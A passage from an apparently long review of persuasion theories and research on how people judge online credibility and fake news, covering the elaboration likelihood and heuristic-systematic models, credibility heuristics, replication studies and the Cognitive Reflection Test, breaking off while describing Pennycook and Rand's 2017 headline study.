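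A more distinctive feature of the elaboration likelihood model is that a single variable can play several roles. A photograph of a flooded street in a news report, for example, can serve as an argument, because it shows the flood, or as a cue, because a professional picture makes the report look respectable. It can also make readers pay more attention to the text or bias how they interpret it. In *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) describe the same range of roles for a confident voice, which can prompt agreement directly or bias what people think about the message. Very fast speech can also be hard to follow, which reduces scrutiny.

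This flexibility helps to explain the contradictory results of the early 1970s. For example, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker found in 1981 that rhetorical questions made uninterested listeners think more about a message but interrupted the thinking of interested ones. The flexibility also makes the theory hard to test, because if an expert source can raise persuasion, lower it or do nothing, almost any result will fit afterwards. Petty and Cacioppo answer that a variable's role depends on how much people are thinking, which researchers can set in advance. A variable should work as a cue when motivation or capacity is low, and as an argument or a source of bias when both are high. In between, it should affect how much people think. The theory is therefore testable, but only if researchers know how much their participants are thinking, and they often infer this from the same results they want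 to explain.

### How much confidence is enough

Chaiken's model is more definite about when a person stops making an effort, and it rests on two principles. The least effort principle holds that people prefer the easier way of reaching a judgement when everything else is equal. The sufficiency principle holds that they will make more effort if the easy way leaves them less confident than they want to be. The confidence they want is called the sufficiency threshold, and the confidence gap is the difference between that threshold and the confidence they have.

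Suppose that a woman reads that the council will close a bridge in her city. On a scale from 0 to 100, her confidence in her judgement of the report starts at 50. She notices that the report comes from a newspaper she knows, and the familiar name adds 15, so she is now at 65. What she does next depends on her threshold:

1. She rarely uses the bridge, so a confidence of 60 is enough for her. The newspaper's name alone has taken her past it, and she stops without reading the details.
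2. She drives across the bridge every day and wants a confidence of 80. The name leaves a gap of 15, and only systematic processing can close it. She reads the whole report and looks for the council's announcement until she reaches 80.
3. She drives across it every day but sees the report on her phone as a meeting is about to start. Her threshold is still 80 and the gap is still 15, but she has no capacity to close it. She is left with a judgement that rests on the newspaper's name, and she isn't as sure of it as she would like to be.

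The numbers are only illustrative, and most experiments infer the threshold from people's behaviour instead of measuring it. But the example shows how people who want to avoid fake news can still be fooled. The scale measures how confident readers are, not whether they are right, so a copied logo closes the gap as well as a genuine one if they don't notice the copy.

Researchers can increase scrutiny by lowering people's confidence or by raising the level of confidence they require. Lowered confidence explains why, in a 1991 study by Maheswaran and Chaiken, people with an unimportant task examined a message carefully only when it clashed with the cue they had received. When the message and the cue agreed, they relied on the cue. People with an important task examined the message carefully in both cases. Readers are therefore least likely to check a headline that fits what they already expect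 from its source.

The evidence for raising the threshold comes from negotiation experiments, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood also review. Business students played the buyer or seller of a car. Many people start a negotiation with the rule of thumb that one side can gain only what the other loses, which was wrong in this case. Students who expected an experienced negotiator and a psychologist to review their decisions a few days later were more likely to abandon the rule, and they tended to reach deals that were better for both sides. Students who believed they had plenty of time also did better than those who believed they had little, which is an effect of capacity.

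Whether people weigh arguments depends on their knowledge as well as their time. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, gave people a message that went against their views. Those who could recall a lot about the subject used what they knew to criticise the message and barely changed their minds. Those who could recall little relied more on whatever cues were available and changed their minds more. A reader with plenty of time but no background in medicine may be in much the same position as a hurried doctor when judging a claim about a vaccine.

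The experiment closest to a crowded news feed is probably a mock presidential election that Richard Lau and David Redlawsk described in 2001. Participants learned about the candidates by clicking on labels such as "Issue Stance" and "Endorsements". Nearly everyone looked at some shortcut information, such as party, endorsements, polls or the candidate's appearance, and people were more likely to rely on it when the labels scrolled past than when they stood still. Using shortcuts made people who knew a lot about politics more likely to vote for the candidate who best suited their own views, but it made people who knew little less likely to do so. More heuristic processing is therefore not always a loss, at least for people who know which shortcuts to use.

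### Wanting to be right and wanting something else

In 1980, Chaiken assumed that people want to reach the right answer. She called this accuracy motivation only later, when she and her colleagues added two other motives. A person with a defence motive wants to protect a belief they already hold, or an interest or group they identify with. A person with an impression motive wants to hold an opinion that other people will approve of. Either motive can lead people to use shortcuts or to think hard.

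Serena Chen, David Shechter and Chaiken compared the accuracy and impression motives in 1996. Participants first read stories meant to make them think about either finding the truth or getting along with people. They then expected to discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should announce election results while some polling stations were still open, and they learned which side the partner favoured. After reading a balanced essay on the issue, they listed their thoughts. Both groups listed about the same number of thoughts on the issue, but the thoughts and opinions of those who had read about getting along leaned towards the partner's view.

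The defence motive can also change how much people think. In a 1997 experiment, Roger Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken showed students a poll of other students on a campus issue in which the participants had a stake. Participants rated the poll as more reliable when it supported their interests. When they also had arguments to read, an unfavourable poll led them to examine the arguments, though selectively, apparently because it widened the confidence gap. A favourable poll seemed to close the gap, and they went straight to the opinion that suited them.

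In a 2003 experiment, Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal students to evaluate a generous job-training programme of the kind that liberals usually support. Students who read nothing about the parties' positions mostly favoured it. Those who read that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it were more likely to oppose it. They did read the proposal, but they interpreted its ambiguous parts to fit their party's position. They believed that party endorsements swayed other Democrats, and Republicans even more, but had hardly affected them.

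*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) also reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic affected their evaluation of arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. Petty and Cacioppo also allow for biased elaboration, so neither model supports the idea that careful thinking is neutral. But relying on prior beliefs isn't always a sign of a motive. Someone who has read ten good studies on a subject is right to be suspicious of an argument that contradicts all of them, and an experiment that finds an influence of prior belief doesn't by itself distinguish this person from a partisan.

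### How cues and arguments combine

Even people who only want to be accurate don't process cues and arguments separately. *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) tested how the two combine by asking people about an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Some participants were told that only a few people were giving their opinions, that these would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others were told that they were among many respondents, that individual opinions hardly mattered, and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere.

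Everyone then read a favourable description of the machine. It came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine known for independent product tests, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount store Kmart. The arguments in it were strong, weak or ambiguous. Participants for whom the task was unimportant followed the source and showed no sign that the quality of the arguments affected them. For the participants who cared, cues and arguments combined in three ways:

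- **An additive effect.** When the source and the arguments agreed, as with a strong case from *Consumer Reports* or a weak one from Kmart, both influenced the final opinion. The participants had read the arguments carefully, and the name still counted for something on top.
- **An attenuating effect.** When the source and the arguments clearly disagreed, the arguments decided the matter. A weak case from *Consumer Reports* didn't benefit from the magazine's good name.
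- **A biasing effect.** When the arguments were ambiguous, the source changed what people thought about them. Participants had more favourable thoughts about the same mixed description when they believed that it came from *Consumer Reports*, and these thoughts then influenced their opinions.

The biasing effect matters most for the argument about fake news, because it describes how a cue can mislead careful readers through their own reasoning. A false story is often ambiguous to someone who has only the text, since the quoted official might exist and the figures are plausible but hard to confirm. A reader who spends longer on such a story may only find more reasons to trust a source she already trusts. But more thought should help when the content is clearly weak, since clear content overrode the source in the experiment.

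Careful people can also pay more attention to how reliable a cue is. In 1998 Peter Darke, Chaiken and several colleagues told students that 80% of students supported, or opposed, a plan for comprehensive exams. The figure came from a poll of either 10 students or 1,000. Students whom the exams would not affect followed the majority whatever the size of the poll. Students whom the exams would affect had more reason to think carefully. They also used the majority opinion as a cue, but gave it more weight when the poll was larger.

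### One kind of thinking or two?

If people can judge a cue carefully or carelessly, as the poll experiment suggests, it's unclear why both models separate cues from arguments. In *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999), Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued against the separation, saying that people treat both as evidence and use a rule to draw a conclusion from it. "She is a doctor, and doctors are usually right about medicine, so this is probably true" has the same structure as "The exam raised scores elsewhere, and what raises scores is good, so this is a good plan".

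Kruglanski and Thompson argued that the difference is in how hard the evidence is to process. In the classic experiments, the cue was nearly always short and came first ("a Princeton professor"), while the arguments were long and came later, so researchers had confounded the type of evidence with its difficulty. To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson gave people a long, detailed description of the source. The source's expertise now influenced involved readers more than uninvolved ones, the reverse of the 1981 result, and a distracting task weakened its influence.

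Petty, Christian Wheeler and George Bizer replied the same year in *Is There One Persuasion Process or More?* They pointed out that the elaboration likelihood model had never equated sources with shortcuts. Any variable can be a cue or an argument, and an involved reader who studies a professor's record in detail is treating it as an argument. The experiments on long source descriptions therefore don't count against the model. They also defended the view that people at the low end of the continuum sometimes think differently, rather than just doing less of the same thinking.

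The best evidence for that view comes from a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which students read either three or nine arguments for a proposal, all strong or all weak. Students with little personal stake in the issue agreed more with the proposal after reading nine arguments than after reading three, even when the arguments were weak. Students with a greater stake agreed more when the extra arguments were strong and less when they were weak. If the students with little stake had simply been evaluating the arguments less thoroughly, the extra weak arguments should have made them slightly less favourable to the proposal, not more.

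Kruglanski can answer that "there are nine arguments" is itself a simple piece of evidence, which indifferent students process because it's easy. The dispute is then largely about what counts as one process, and experiments on persuasion have not settled it. The objection about difficulty is more useful, because it changes what a researcher should look for. Checking who runs a website, who pays for it and what it has published before takes thought, even though it concerns the source, while a reader may accept a one-line slogan in a headline, which is content, without thinking at all.

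### Testing the foundation

Much research on online credibility now assumes that people weigh arguments when they are motivated and able to, so it matters how well the original results hold up. In the first large check, *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) pooled the existing experiments and found that people whose own outcomes depended on an issue responded more to strong arguments and less to weak ones. But this pattern appeared mainly in studies by researchers with links to Ohio State University, where Petty and Cacioppo had trained, and was much less clear in other studies. A later dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, describes the results of such studies as "somewhat unstable". Christopher Carpenter's larger meta-analysis in 2015 gave the model more support, finding that argument quality generally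 made more difference when people had the motivation and ability to think.

Researchers have tested a related claim about personality more directly. The need for cognition is the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking. In 1982, Cacioppo and Petty published a questionnaire to measure it, on which high scorers agree with statements about liking complex problems. If such people are always somewhat motivated to think, they should distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments than other people do.

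In 1983, John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and Katherine Morris tested this with students from the top and bottom thirds of the need for cognition scale, who read strong or weak arguments, again for a comprehensive exam. The students found the strong arguments much more convincing, and the gap was wider among those who enjoyed thinking. Argument quality accounted for 59% of the variation between students that other factors didn't explain, a measure called partial eta squared. By the same measure, the widening of the gap with need for cognition accounted for 17%. Both effects are very large for social psychology, and the sample was only a little over 100 students.

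*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison with 2,365 students at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. Strong arguments again persuaded people more, though the effect shrank from 59% to about 3%. The interaction practically disappeared, at about 0.005% (p = .72), and the data ruled out anything much above 0.2%. In this sample, people who enjoyed thinking were no better than others at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones.

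The failure may have had technical causes. To save time, the team measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the original 34, and the short version was less reliable (0.67 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect). Unreliable measurement makes real differences look smaller, but the team doubted that it could have hidden the whole effect in a sample of that size. The interaction still didn't appear when they compared only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as the 1983 study had done. The gap between the strong and weak arguments was also much smaller than in 1983, which could have left too little for need for cognition to widen. But the interaction was no stronger at universities where that gap was larger, and if anything it was weaker.

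Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the replication had departed from what earlier research recommended. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested this criticism in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications* (2017). They ran the Many Labs 3 procedure alongside their own revised one, and only the revised one produced the interaction. This seemed to settle the argument in favour of the original finding.

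*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the revised procedure by members of the Many Labs team, at nine sites with 1,219 participants. They again found the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality (p < .001), but they did not replicate the advantage of the revised procedure over the old one (p = .135). The interaction was also much smaller than Luttrell and his colleagues had estimated. It accounted for roughly 2% of the variation, compared with 17% in 1983. A study as small as the original would miss an effect of that size more often than not.

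The procedures may still differ in how well they work even though no difference was found, because it takes a very large sample to show that one produces a stronger interaction than the other. The plausible range for the interaction in the nine-site study, from about 0.6% to 5%, lies entirely above the range in Many Labs 3, so the procedure may matter. The nine-site team recommends the revised procedure, with large samples, for future research.

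These replications all concern a personality trait, and none varied distraction or personal stakes, so they don't directly test the 1976 and 1981 experiments. But they give a reason to doubt that the effects in those experiments were as large as reported, because the experiments came from the same period and used similar messages and sample sizes. Distraction and stakes may well change how people weigh arguments, but probably by less than the 1981 table shows.

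## From 2002: the shortcuts people use to judge online information

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose a message, attached a source to it and made sure that participants noticed both. Someone who visits a website has to work out who wrote it and which of its many features matter, and can leave at any time. Researchers who turned to the web kept the main idea of the persuasion models, that people evaluate information closely only when they have the motivation and capacity. But they first had to find out what visitors look at.

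### 2,440 comments on 100 websites

The best-known study came from Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab, which worked with the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. For *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) recruited 2,684 people through charities, which received $5 for each supporter who took part. A computer randomly assigned each person one of ten subjects, such as health or finance, and two live websites on that subject. Participants looked at both sites, chose the more credible one and could leave comments explaining their choice.

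Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, with a third settling disagreements, and a comment could count under several topics. "Design look", which covered layout, typography, images and colours, came up in 46.1% of the comments. One man admitted his reason was superficial, but he had first noticed that one site was a soothing green and the other a jarring purple. The organisation of the information came up in 28.5% of comments, its accuracy in 14.3%, and the site's name or reputation in 14.1%. Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy, although people in a telephone poll earlier that year had called such policies vital.

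Counting comments shows what people mention when asked to explain a judgement, but not how much each feature affected it. A visitor may choose a bank's website because she recognises the bank, and then write that the site "looks professional". The figure of 46.1% is a share of comments, favourable and unfavourable, not of people whom the design persuaded, but Fogg and colleagues describe it in their summary as nearly half of all consumers. Participants ranked sites 5,242 times and left fewer than half as many comments, so most rankings had no recorded reason.

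The order of the list also depends on how the categories were drawn. Fogg and colleagues acknowledge that design look may have been the broadest category. If they had counted colours, layout and typography separately, the organisation of the information might have come first. The participants were helping a charity rather than looking for something they needed, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that such people will judge sites by their appearance. In a parallel study, 15 experts in health and finance reviewed sites in their own fields and cared much less about how the sites looked.

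The participants found the sites of the Mayo Clinic, Intelihealth and the US National Institutes of Health the most credible of the health sites, and the Mayo Clinic's site won about 77% of its comparisons. The New York Times came first among the news sites. These choices suggest that people who give fonts and colours as their reasons may still choose reasonable sites, though Fogg and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of any site.

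### Noticing a feature and interpreting it

Fogg explained the gap between the poll and the comments with his prominence-interpretation theory. A feature affects credibility only if a visitor notices it (prominence) and then judges it to be a good or bad sign (interpretation). The poll measured only interpretation, because the interviewer brought up privacy policies and people said they mattered. On a real site, hardly anyone seemed to notice whether there was a privacy policy.

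Suppose that a privacy policy raises a site's credibility by 10 points for visitors who notice it, but only 1 in 100 does. The average gain is 0.1 points. If a neat design adds only 2 points but half of the visitors notice it, the average gain is 1 point. The design would then have ten times the average effect, even though the privacy policy has five times the effect on visitors who notice it.

According to Metzger and Flanagin, prominence depends on the visitor's involvement and experience, the task and time pressure, while interpretation depends on things like prior knowledge, culture and expectations. Visitors keep noticing and interpreting features until they reach a verdict or run out of time. Overload could therefore affect credibility judgements by reducing the number of features people notice, even if they would interpret each one sensibly.

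The theory also explains why a fabricated news site can seem credible by getting right only the few things visitors notice. Likewise, a corrections policy that nobody reads doesn't make a careful publisher seem more credible. But Fogg and colleagues acknowledge that comments are an imperfect measure of what people notice, because people may notice things they never write about.

### Carrying the persuasion models over to the web

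The communication researcher Miriam Metzger adapted the persuasion models more directly. In *Making sense of credibility on the Web*, Metzger (2007) reviewed research on how people evaluate online information and proposed a dual-processing model, in which motivation and ability determine whether people evaluate a page at all, and then how thoroughly. Someone looking up a band may not care whether the page is right. Someone choosing between two treatments for a sick parent has a strong reason to care, and will evaluate the page analytically if they have the time and skill, or go by its design or a gut feeling if they don't.

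This differs from the older models in two ways. First, participants in persuasion experiments had to give an opinion, whereas a web user can read a page without ever asking whether it is credible. Second, a person who uses the analytic strategy looks harder at a wider range of evidence, including the author and the site as well as the arguments. That fits Kruglanski and Thompson's point that judging a source can take as much thought as judging an argument.

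Much of the evidence for the model comes from what people say they do. Metzger and Flanagin report that people claim to make more effort to verify factual information than entertainment, as the model predicts. In a survey of 3,991 American adults, respondents reported using both strategies. They said they double-checked facts and looked at other websites, but also relied on gut feelings and made quick decisions. Given the privacy policy example, they may double-check less than they say. In other studies, people said they verified online information only "rarely" to "occasionally".

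A student thesis at the University of Twente, Maas's *The Role of Motivation in Credibility Evaluations of Online Information*, casts doubt on what the model predicts for highly motivated people. Maas analysed transcripts from participants with different degrees of motivation. Barely motivated participants did not evaluate credibility in any meaningful way, which fits the model. Strongly motivated participants did, but only with heuristics. They seemed to avoid the need for more systematic evaluation by searching only in scientific search engines. This is a small piece of evidence, but the strategy makes sense, because people who choose a good place to look have already done some of the checking.

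Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) found in *Trust Online* that young adults judged a page's credibility by how they had arrived at it as well as by what was on it.

### Cues that come from the interface

In Metzger's model the cues come from the author, the message or the site. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, argued that the technology also supplies cues, whatever the content. The name stands for modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each can affect credibility when a feature of the interface displays a cue, the cue brings a learned rule to mind, and the rule leads to a judgement. For example, a news site's list of its most e-mailed stories is a cue that other readers liked them, which brings to mind the rule that what many people like is probably good.

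As in Chaiken's model, the rule affects the judgement only if it comes to mind and seems to apply. But people often don't know they are applying a rule and simply feel that the page is credible, which is another reason to be careful with evidence from comments and focus groups.

In an experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass, participants read identical news stories but were told different things about who had chosen them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they believed a computer had chosen them than when they believed news editors had. Sundar explains this by a "machine heuristic", the rule that a machine has no ideology and is therefore objective. The stories did best when participants believed other users had chosen them.

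The model's weakness is that one feature can bring opposite rules to mind. A flashy new format may seem cool and therefore credible, or it may seem like bells and whistles that cover up thin content. Sundar lists both possibilities, and the model doesn't predict which rule people will apply. The elaboration likelihood model has a similar problem, but it at least ties a variable's role to how much people are thinking.

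Sundar also says that people rely on cues because of overload, and calls cues the main solution to it. But he adds that people rely on them even when they aren't overloaded, because they prefer not to spend more effort than a judgement needs. If he is right, web users' reliance on cues is not evidence that overload caused it.

### Six shortcuts

Metzger's model includes heuristics but does not identify which ones people use. To find out, Metzger, Flanagin and Medders held focus groups with 109 people for *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* (2010). Most participants relied on other people to help them judge credibility, often through tools such as ratings, and they routinely used quick rules instead of examining information closely. The researchers identified six of these rules.

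People using the *reputation* heuristic prefer sources whose names they recognise. A commuter checking whether tomorrow's rail strike is going ahead, for example, opens the national broadcaster's page and skips a site she has never heard of. This works well when the source has a long public record, since frequent errors would damage its reputation. But advertising can make a name familiar without such a record, and a forger can copy a logo or register a web address that differs from the real one by a single letter.

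People who use the *endorsement* heuristic believe what others believe, whether those others are friends or strangers whose ratings a site has averaged. Hundreds of independent reviews are often better evidence about a hotel than its own description, because the reviewers have stayed there. Metzger and Flanagin add that a single contributor can hardly manipulate an average. If 100 honest reviews average 3 stars, one fake five-star review raises the average by only 0.02. But somebody who buys 100 fake five-star reviews can raise it to 4.

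The *consistency* heuristic is to accept something once another independent source agrees with it. For example, a man reads that a supermarket has recalled a brand of baby food, finds the same report on a second site and stops looking. The heuristic is only reliable if the sources really are independent. Suppose three sites each get one story in five wrong. If they make their mistakes separately, all three will be wrong about the same story less than 1% of the time, but if two of them copy the third, that rises to 20%. Someone who runs several websites can create this kind of agreement at will. Metzger and Flanagin note that the rule is hard to classify, because looking for a second source takes some effort and can be part of careful evaluation.

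With the *self-confirmation* heuristic, people find information credible if it fits what they already believe, regardless of how well it is supported. A woman who thinks that her city's mayor is corrupt will readily accept a story about a secret bank account. The heuristic works well if her existing view rests on good evidence, because a claim that contradicts a lot of evidence is usually wrong. It is also the easiest of the six to exploit, because someone who invents a story only needs to know what the audience already suspects and doesn't have to forge a logo or buy reviews.

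The other two rules mostly give people reasons to disbelieve. *Expectancy violation* means rejecting a site, without looking further, because something about it is not as it should be. For example, a page that claims to belong to a tax office might contain spelling mistakes or ask for more personal details than it could need. The rule takes almost no effort and catches careless fraudsters, but it misses those who copy the real page word for word, and it counts against honest volunteers who can't spell.

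*Persuasive intent* is the rule that information is suspect if somebody seems to be selling something. Flanagin, Winter and Metzger (2018), in *Making sense of credibility in complex information environments*, describe how people who find unexpected advertisements on a noncommercial site may mistrust the site at once. Readers have good reason to be wary of a page about back pain that also sells a remedy for it. Sellers can get around the rule by hiding their motive, for instance by putting the same claims on a plain page that looks like an independent review. The rule may also make small news sites that openly fund themselves with advertisements look less credible than a lobby group that doesn't need any.

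The six rules rely on cues that differ in how hard they are to fake. The theories that Metzger and Flanagin review predict that people will give more weight to cues a source can't easily control, and there is some evidence that they do. Consumer reviews predicted trust in an online shop better than the shop's reputation or its security seals, which the shop controls more easily. Friends' comments on a Facebook profile also had more effect on how attractive the owner seemed than the owner's own comments did. Giving these cues more weight helps only as long as the reviews and comments really come from other people.

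Focus groups reveal which rules people can describe, but not how often or how strongly people rely on them. Flanagin, Winter and Metzger tested two of these rules in an experiment with a representative sample of American internet users, who read encyclopedia entries supposedly from experts, ordinary users or a mixture of the two. Participants found the expert entries most credible, as the reputation rule would suggest. The researchers also expected one-sided entries to seem less credible, since readers expect an encyclopedia to be balanced. But participants found balanced entries more credible than one-sided ones only when the entries supposedly came from the mixed group.

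### When the name means nothing

The reputation shortcut works only if readers notice the source's name and recognise it. Ross Arguedas and colleagues cite a survey of eight European countries in which between a third and a half of people said they were unfamiliar with the news sources they saw on social media, or paid no attention to them. Their own study examined this situation in four countries.

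The researchers began with online focus groups and long interviews, in which participants rarely mentioned how journalists work and instead described various cues. In the last round, 100 people opened Facebook, Google or WhatsApp on their own screens and said what they were thinking as they scrolled. This let the researchers see judgements as people made them, which a focus group cannot do. For this round they chose people who trusted few news outlets and had little interest in politics, so the results may overstate how much the general public relies on cues.

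Ross Arguedas and colleagues sorted the cues into three kinds. Content cues come from the item and its presentation, such as figures, photographs or a headline that matches the story. Social cues come from other people's activity on a platform, and platform cues come from how the platform arranges or labels items. The cues were much the same in all four countries but varied more between platforms, which supports Sundar's view that the interface matters.

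Participants relied heavily on pictures. A British participant preferred live video on Facebook to news outlets because he could see the events for himself. A Brazilian participant looking at reports about a fossil decided not to click on the only one with a drawing, since all the others had a photograph. Preferring photographs makes sense for a street protest, where a photograph is some evidence that it happened, but it works badly for an extinct animal, which nobody can photograph alive.

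Several participants used the consistency rule. Artur, from Brazil, said that if three websites report the same thing, it is true. Some people were therefore suspicious of news they had not seen elsewhere. This protects them from many made-up stories, but it also leads them to doubt the first outlet to report a real scandal. The rule is least useful for breaking news, when readers have the fewest other ways to judge.

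### How much the cues matter

Researchers often say that people use cues to save effort, but few had measured how much effort cues save. Meinert and Krämer (2022), in *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, asked 185 people to make 48 choices between two sources for a post. Participants saw only plus and minus signs showing whether each option had an expert source, good ratings from other users, a picture and a long text.

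People took 4.7 seconds on average to choose between two options that differed in expertise, and 7.1 seconds when the options didn't differ. They also felt slightly surer of their choices when expertise differed. In a separate task, they rated the credibility of the expert sources at 5.39 out of 7 and that of the others at 4.14. An expertise cue therefore seems to make decisions faster and easier. It's less clear how often the cue determined the choice, because the paper's text gives the figure as 45.7% for how often people picked the expert source when expertise differed, while the counts in its table add up to 79%.

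The other cues changed how long people took to choose, so people were not ignoring everything except expertise. When expertise differed and there was one additional cue, choices took 4.0 seconds if that cue was negative and 5.2 seconds if it was positive. The fastest choices, at 3.5 seconds, were between options that did not differ in expertise. People also choose more quickly whenever one option has an obvious advantage of any kind. Since there was no text to read, the experiment can't show that a cue replaced attention to content.

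In their meta-analysis, *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, Ou and Ho (2024) pooled 85 studies with 37,616 participants. They reported the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Credibility was most closely related to the quality of the arguments (.47) and the credibility of the source (.42), followed by how easy the message was to read (.33). The correlation was .26 for the source's expertise and .13 for the number of sources, which includes endorsements by other users.

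Ou and Ho take the first figure as a sign that people analyse content as well as cues, and don't simply avoid thinking whenever they can. But it may not mean that web users usually weigh arguments. In a survey, the same person often rates both the arguments and the message's credibility, and someone who believes a message is likely to think well of its arguments. The correlations for argument quality, source credibility, expertise and several other factors were higher in surveys than in experiments, where researchers can vary one feature at a time. The order of the factors is probably more reliable than the size of their correlations.

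The interface features had small effects (.11 for interactivity and .09 for the choice between formats such as text and video). These features may matter little, or they may make some people more likely to believe what they read and others less likely, as Sundar's model allows. Knowing about the topic had no reliable relationship with credibility overall (.06). On social media, people who knew more tended to find what they read slightly less credible (−.07).

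### From believing to sharing

The argument about fake news concerns what people share as well as what they find credible. Sun and Xie (2026), in *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, pooled 31 studies of five cues. The last column of the table converts each correlation into more familiar terms, assuming that half of all people share a false item and that the cue divides people into two equal groups.

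| Cue | Correlation with sharing misinformation | Share who pass it on, with the cue and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling anxious | .343 | 67% and 33% |
| Fits what the person already believes | .249 | 62% and 38% |
| Other people endorse it | .125 | 56% and 44% |
| Fact-checking label | −.115 | 44% and 56% |
| Comes from an authority | no effect | 50% and 50% |

Sun and Xie treat anxiety, the strongest factor, as an affective heuristic, meaning that people use their own feeling as a cue, rather than a feature of the post such as a logo. A parent made anxious by a frightening story about tap water may forward it to other parents in case it is true, even if she doesn't believe it, because a false alarm seems to do little harm. It is unclear from the correlation whether the anxiety comes first, since people who share a lot of alarming news may also become more anxious.

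The result for authority seems inconsistent with Ou and Ho's, in which a credible or expert source was associated with greater credibility. But the two analyses measured different outcomes, and people may find a health ministry's message credible without wanting to share it, since sharing depends on what friends will find interesting as well as on what is true. Sun and Xie's analysis also covers only false items, so it can't separate poor discernment from a general readiness to share.

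Sun and Xie start from the premise that information overload makes people rely more on cues when they decide what to share. Their pooled correlations measure how strongly each cue is associated with sharing, but don't test whether overload strengthens that association. The correlation of .125 for endorsement could be the same if every participant had seen only one post. If it were .05 among people with little to read and .20 among people with a lot, overload would be a plausible explanation for the difference.

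## From 2016: do reflective people resist fake news?

Some people question their first impressions more than others do, regardless of how many posts they see. If careful evaluation protects against fake news, these people should believe less of it. Psychologists had a pressing reason to test this after the 2016 US presidential election. Pennycook and Rand's *Lazy, not biased* (2019), the best-known study of the question, opens with an analysis of Facebook showing that the 20 most popular false stories drew more likes, comments and shares than the 20 most popular true ones in the last three months of the campaign.

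Most studies of this question only compare people with one another. Unlike the persuasion experiments, they don't change people's situation, so they can't show that reflection itself helps people resist fake news.

### The ball costs five cents

Most of these studies use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and test-takers must work out what the ball costs.

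The right answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The answer that comes to mind is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. In one study that Pennycook and Rand cite, 65% of people answered ten cents. Most of them could surely have done the sum that shows the mistake, so the question tests whether people stop to check an answer that feels right.

The original test has three questions, all with numbers. Later versions add puzzles that need no arithmetic, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. (The tempting answer is first, and the right one is second.)

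The test measures a general disposition to question intuitions, not how carefully anyone read a particular headline, so a person who solves all the puzzles may still skim the news. Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022), in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, recorded how long 2,622 Americans took to judge each headline. High scorers took no longer than low scorers (correlation −.03), and people who took longer were, if anything, slightly less accurate. High scorers may think harder in the same time, know more, or have better first impressions. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about systematic processing.

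### Finding the truth or defending a side

Pennycook and Rand compared two accounts of how reasoning affects political beliefs. In the account they call classical, people make mistakes when they trust a wrong intuition, and thinking corrects those mistakes. If so, reflective people should reject false stories and accept true ones, whichever party the stories favour.

The other, identity-protective account comes mainly from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. One voter's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but it can lose the voter friends. People therefore have a good reason to hold their group's views, and those who reason well are better at finding arguments for those views. Kahan also calls this motivated System 2 reasoning, where System 2 is a common name for slow, deliberate thought.

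Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues tested it with an invented trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among people who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get the right answer. Other participants were told that the same figures showed the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In this version, being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited people's politics, so the political divide was widest among those who were best with numbers.

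The two accounts make the same predictions for some headlines and opposite predictions for others:

| Headline | More reflective readers, if reasoning serves the truth | More reflective readers, if reasoning serves their side |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits the reader's side | Believe it less | Believe it more |
| False, suits the other side | Believe it less | Believe it less |
| True, suits the reader's side | Believe it more | Believe it more |
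| True, suits the other side | Believe it more | Believe it less |

Researchers can test the two accounts against each other only with false headlines that suit the reader and true headlines that don't. Both accounts could also be partly right, because reflective people might be better at telling true from false and still set a lower bar for believing news that suits them. Researchers call it motivated reflection when the gap between that bar and the one for news that doesn't suit them is wider among more analytic people.

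### Lazy, not biased

In January 2017, Pennycook and Rand recruited 802 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw 30 headlines in the format of Facebook posts. The 15 false headlines came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and the 15 true ones came from mainstream outlets such as NPR and *The Washington Post*. Of each 15, five suited Democrats, five suited Republicans and five had no political content. One false headline that suited Republicans was "Election Night: Hillary Was Drunk, Got Physical With Mook and Podesta" (the two men ran Clinton's campaign).

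Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale and then took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Pennycook and Rand grouped participants by whether they would pick Clinton or Trump if forced to choose. That summer they repeated the analysis with 2,644 people and 24 political headlines, almost half of them new, bringing the total to 3,446 participants.

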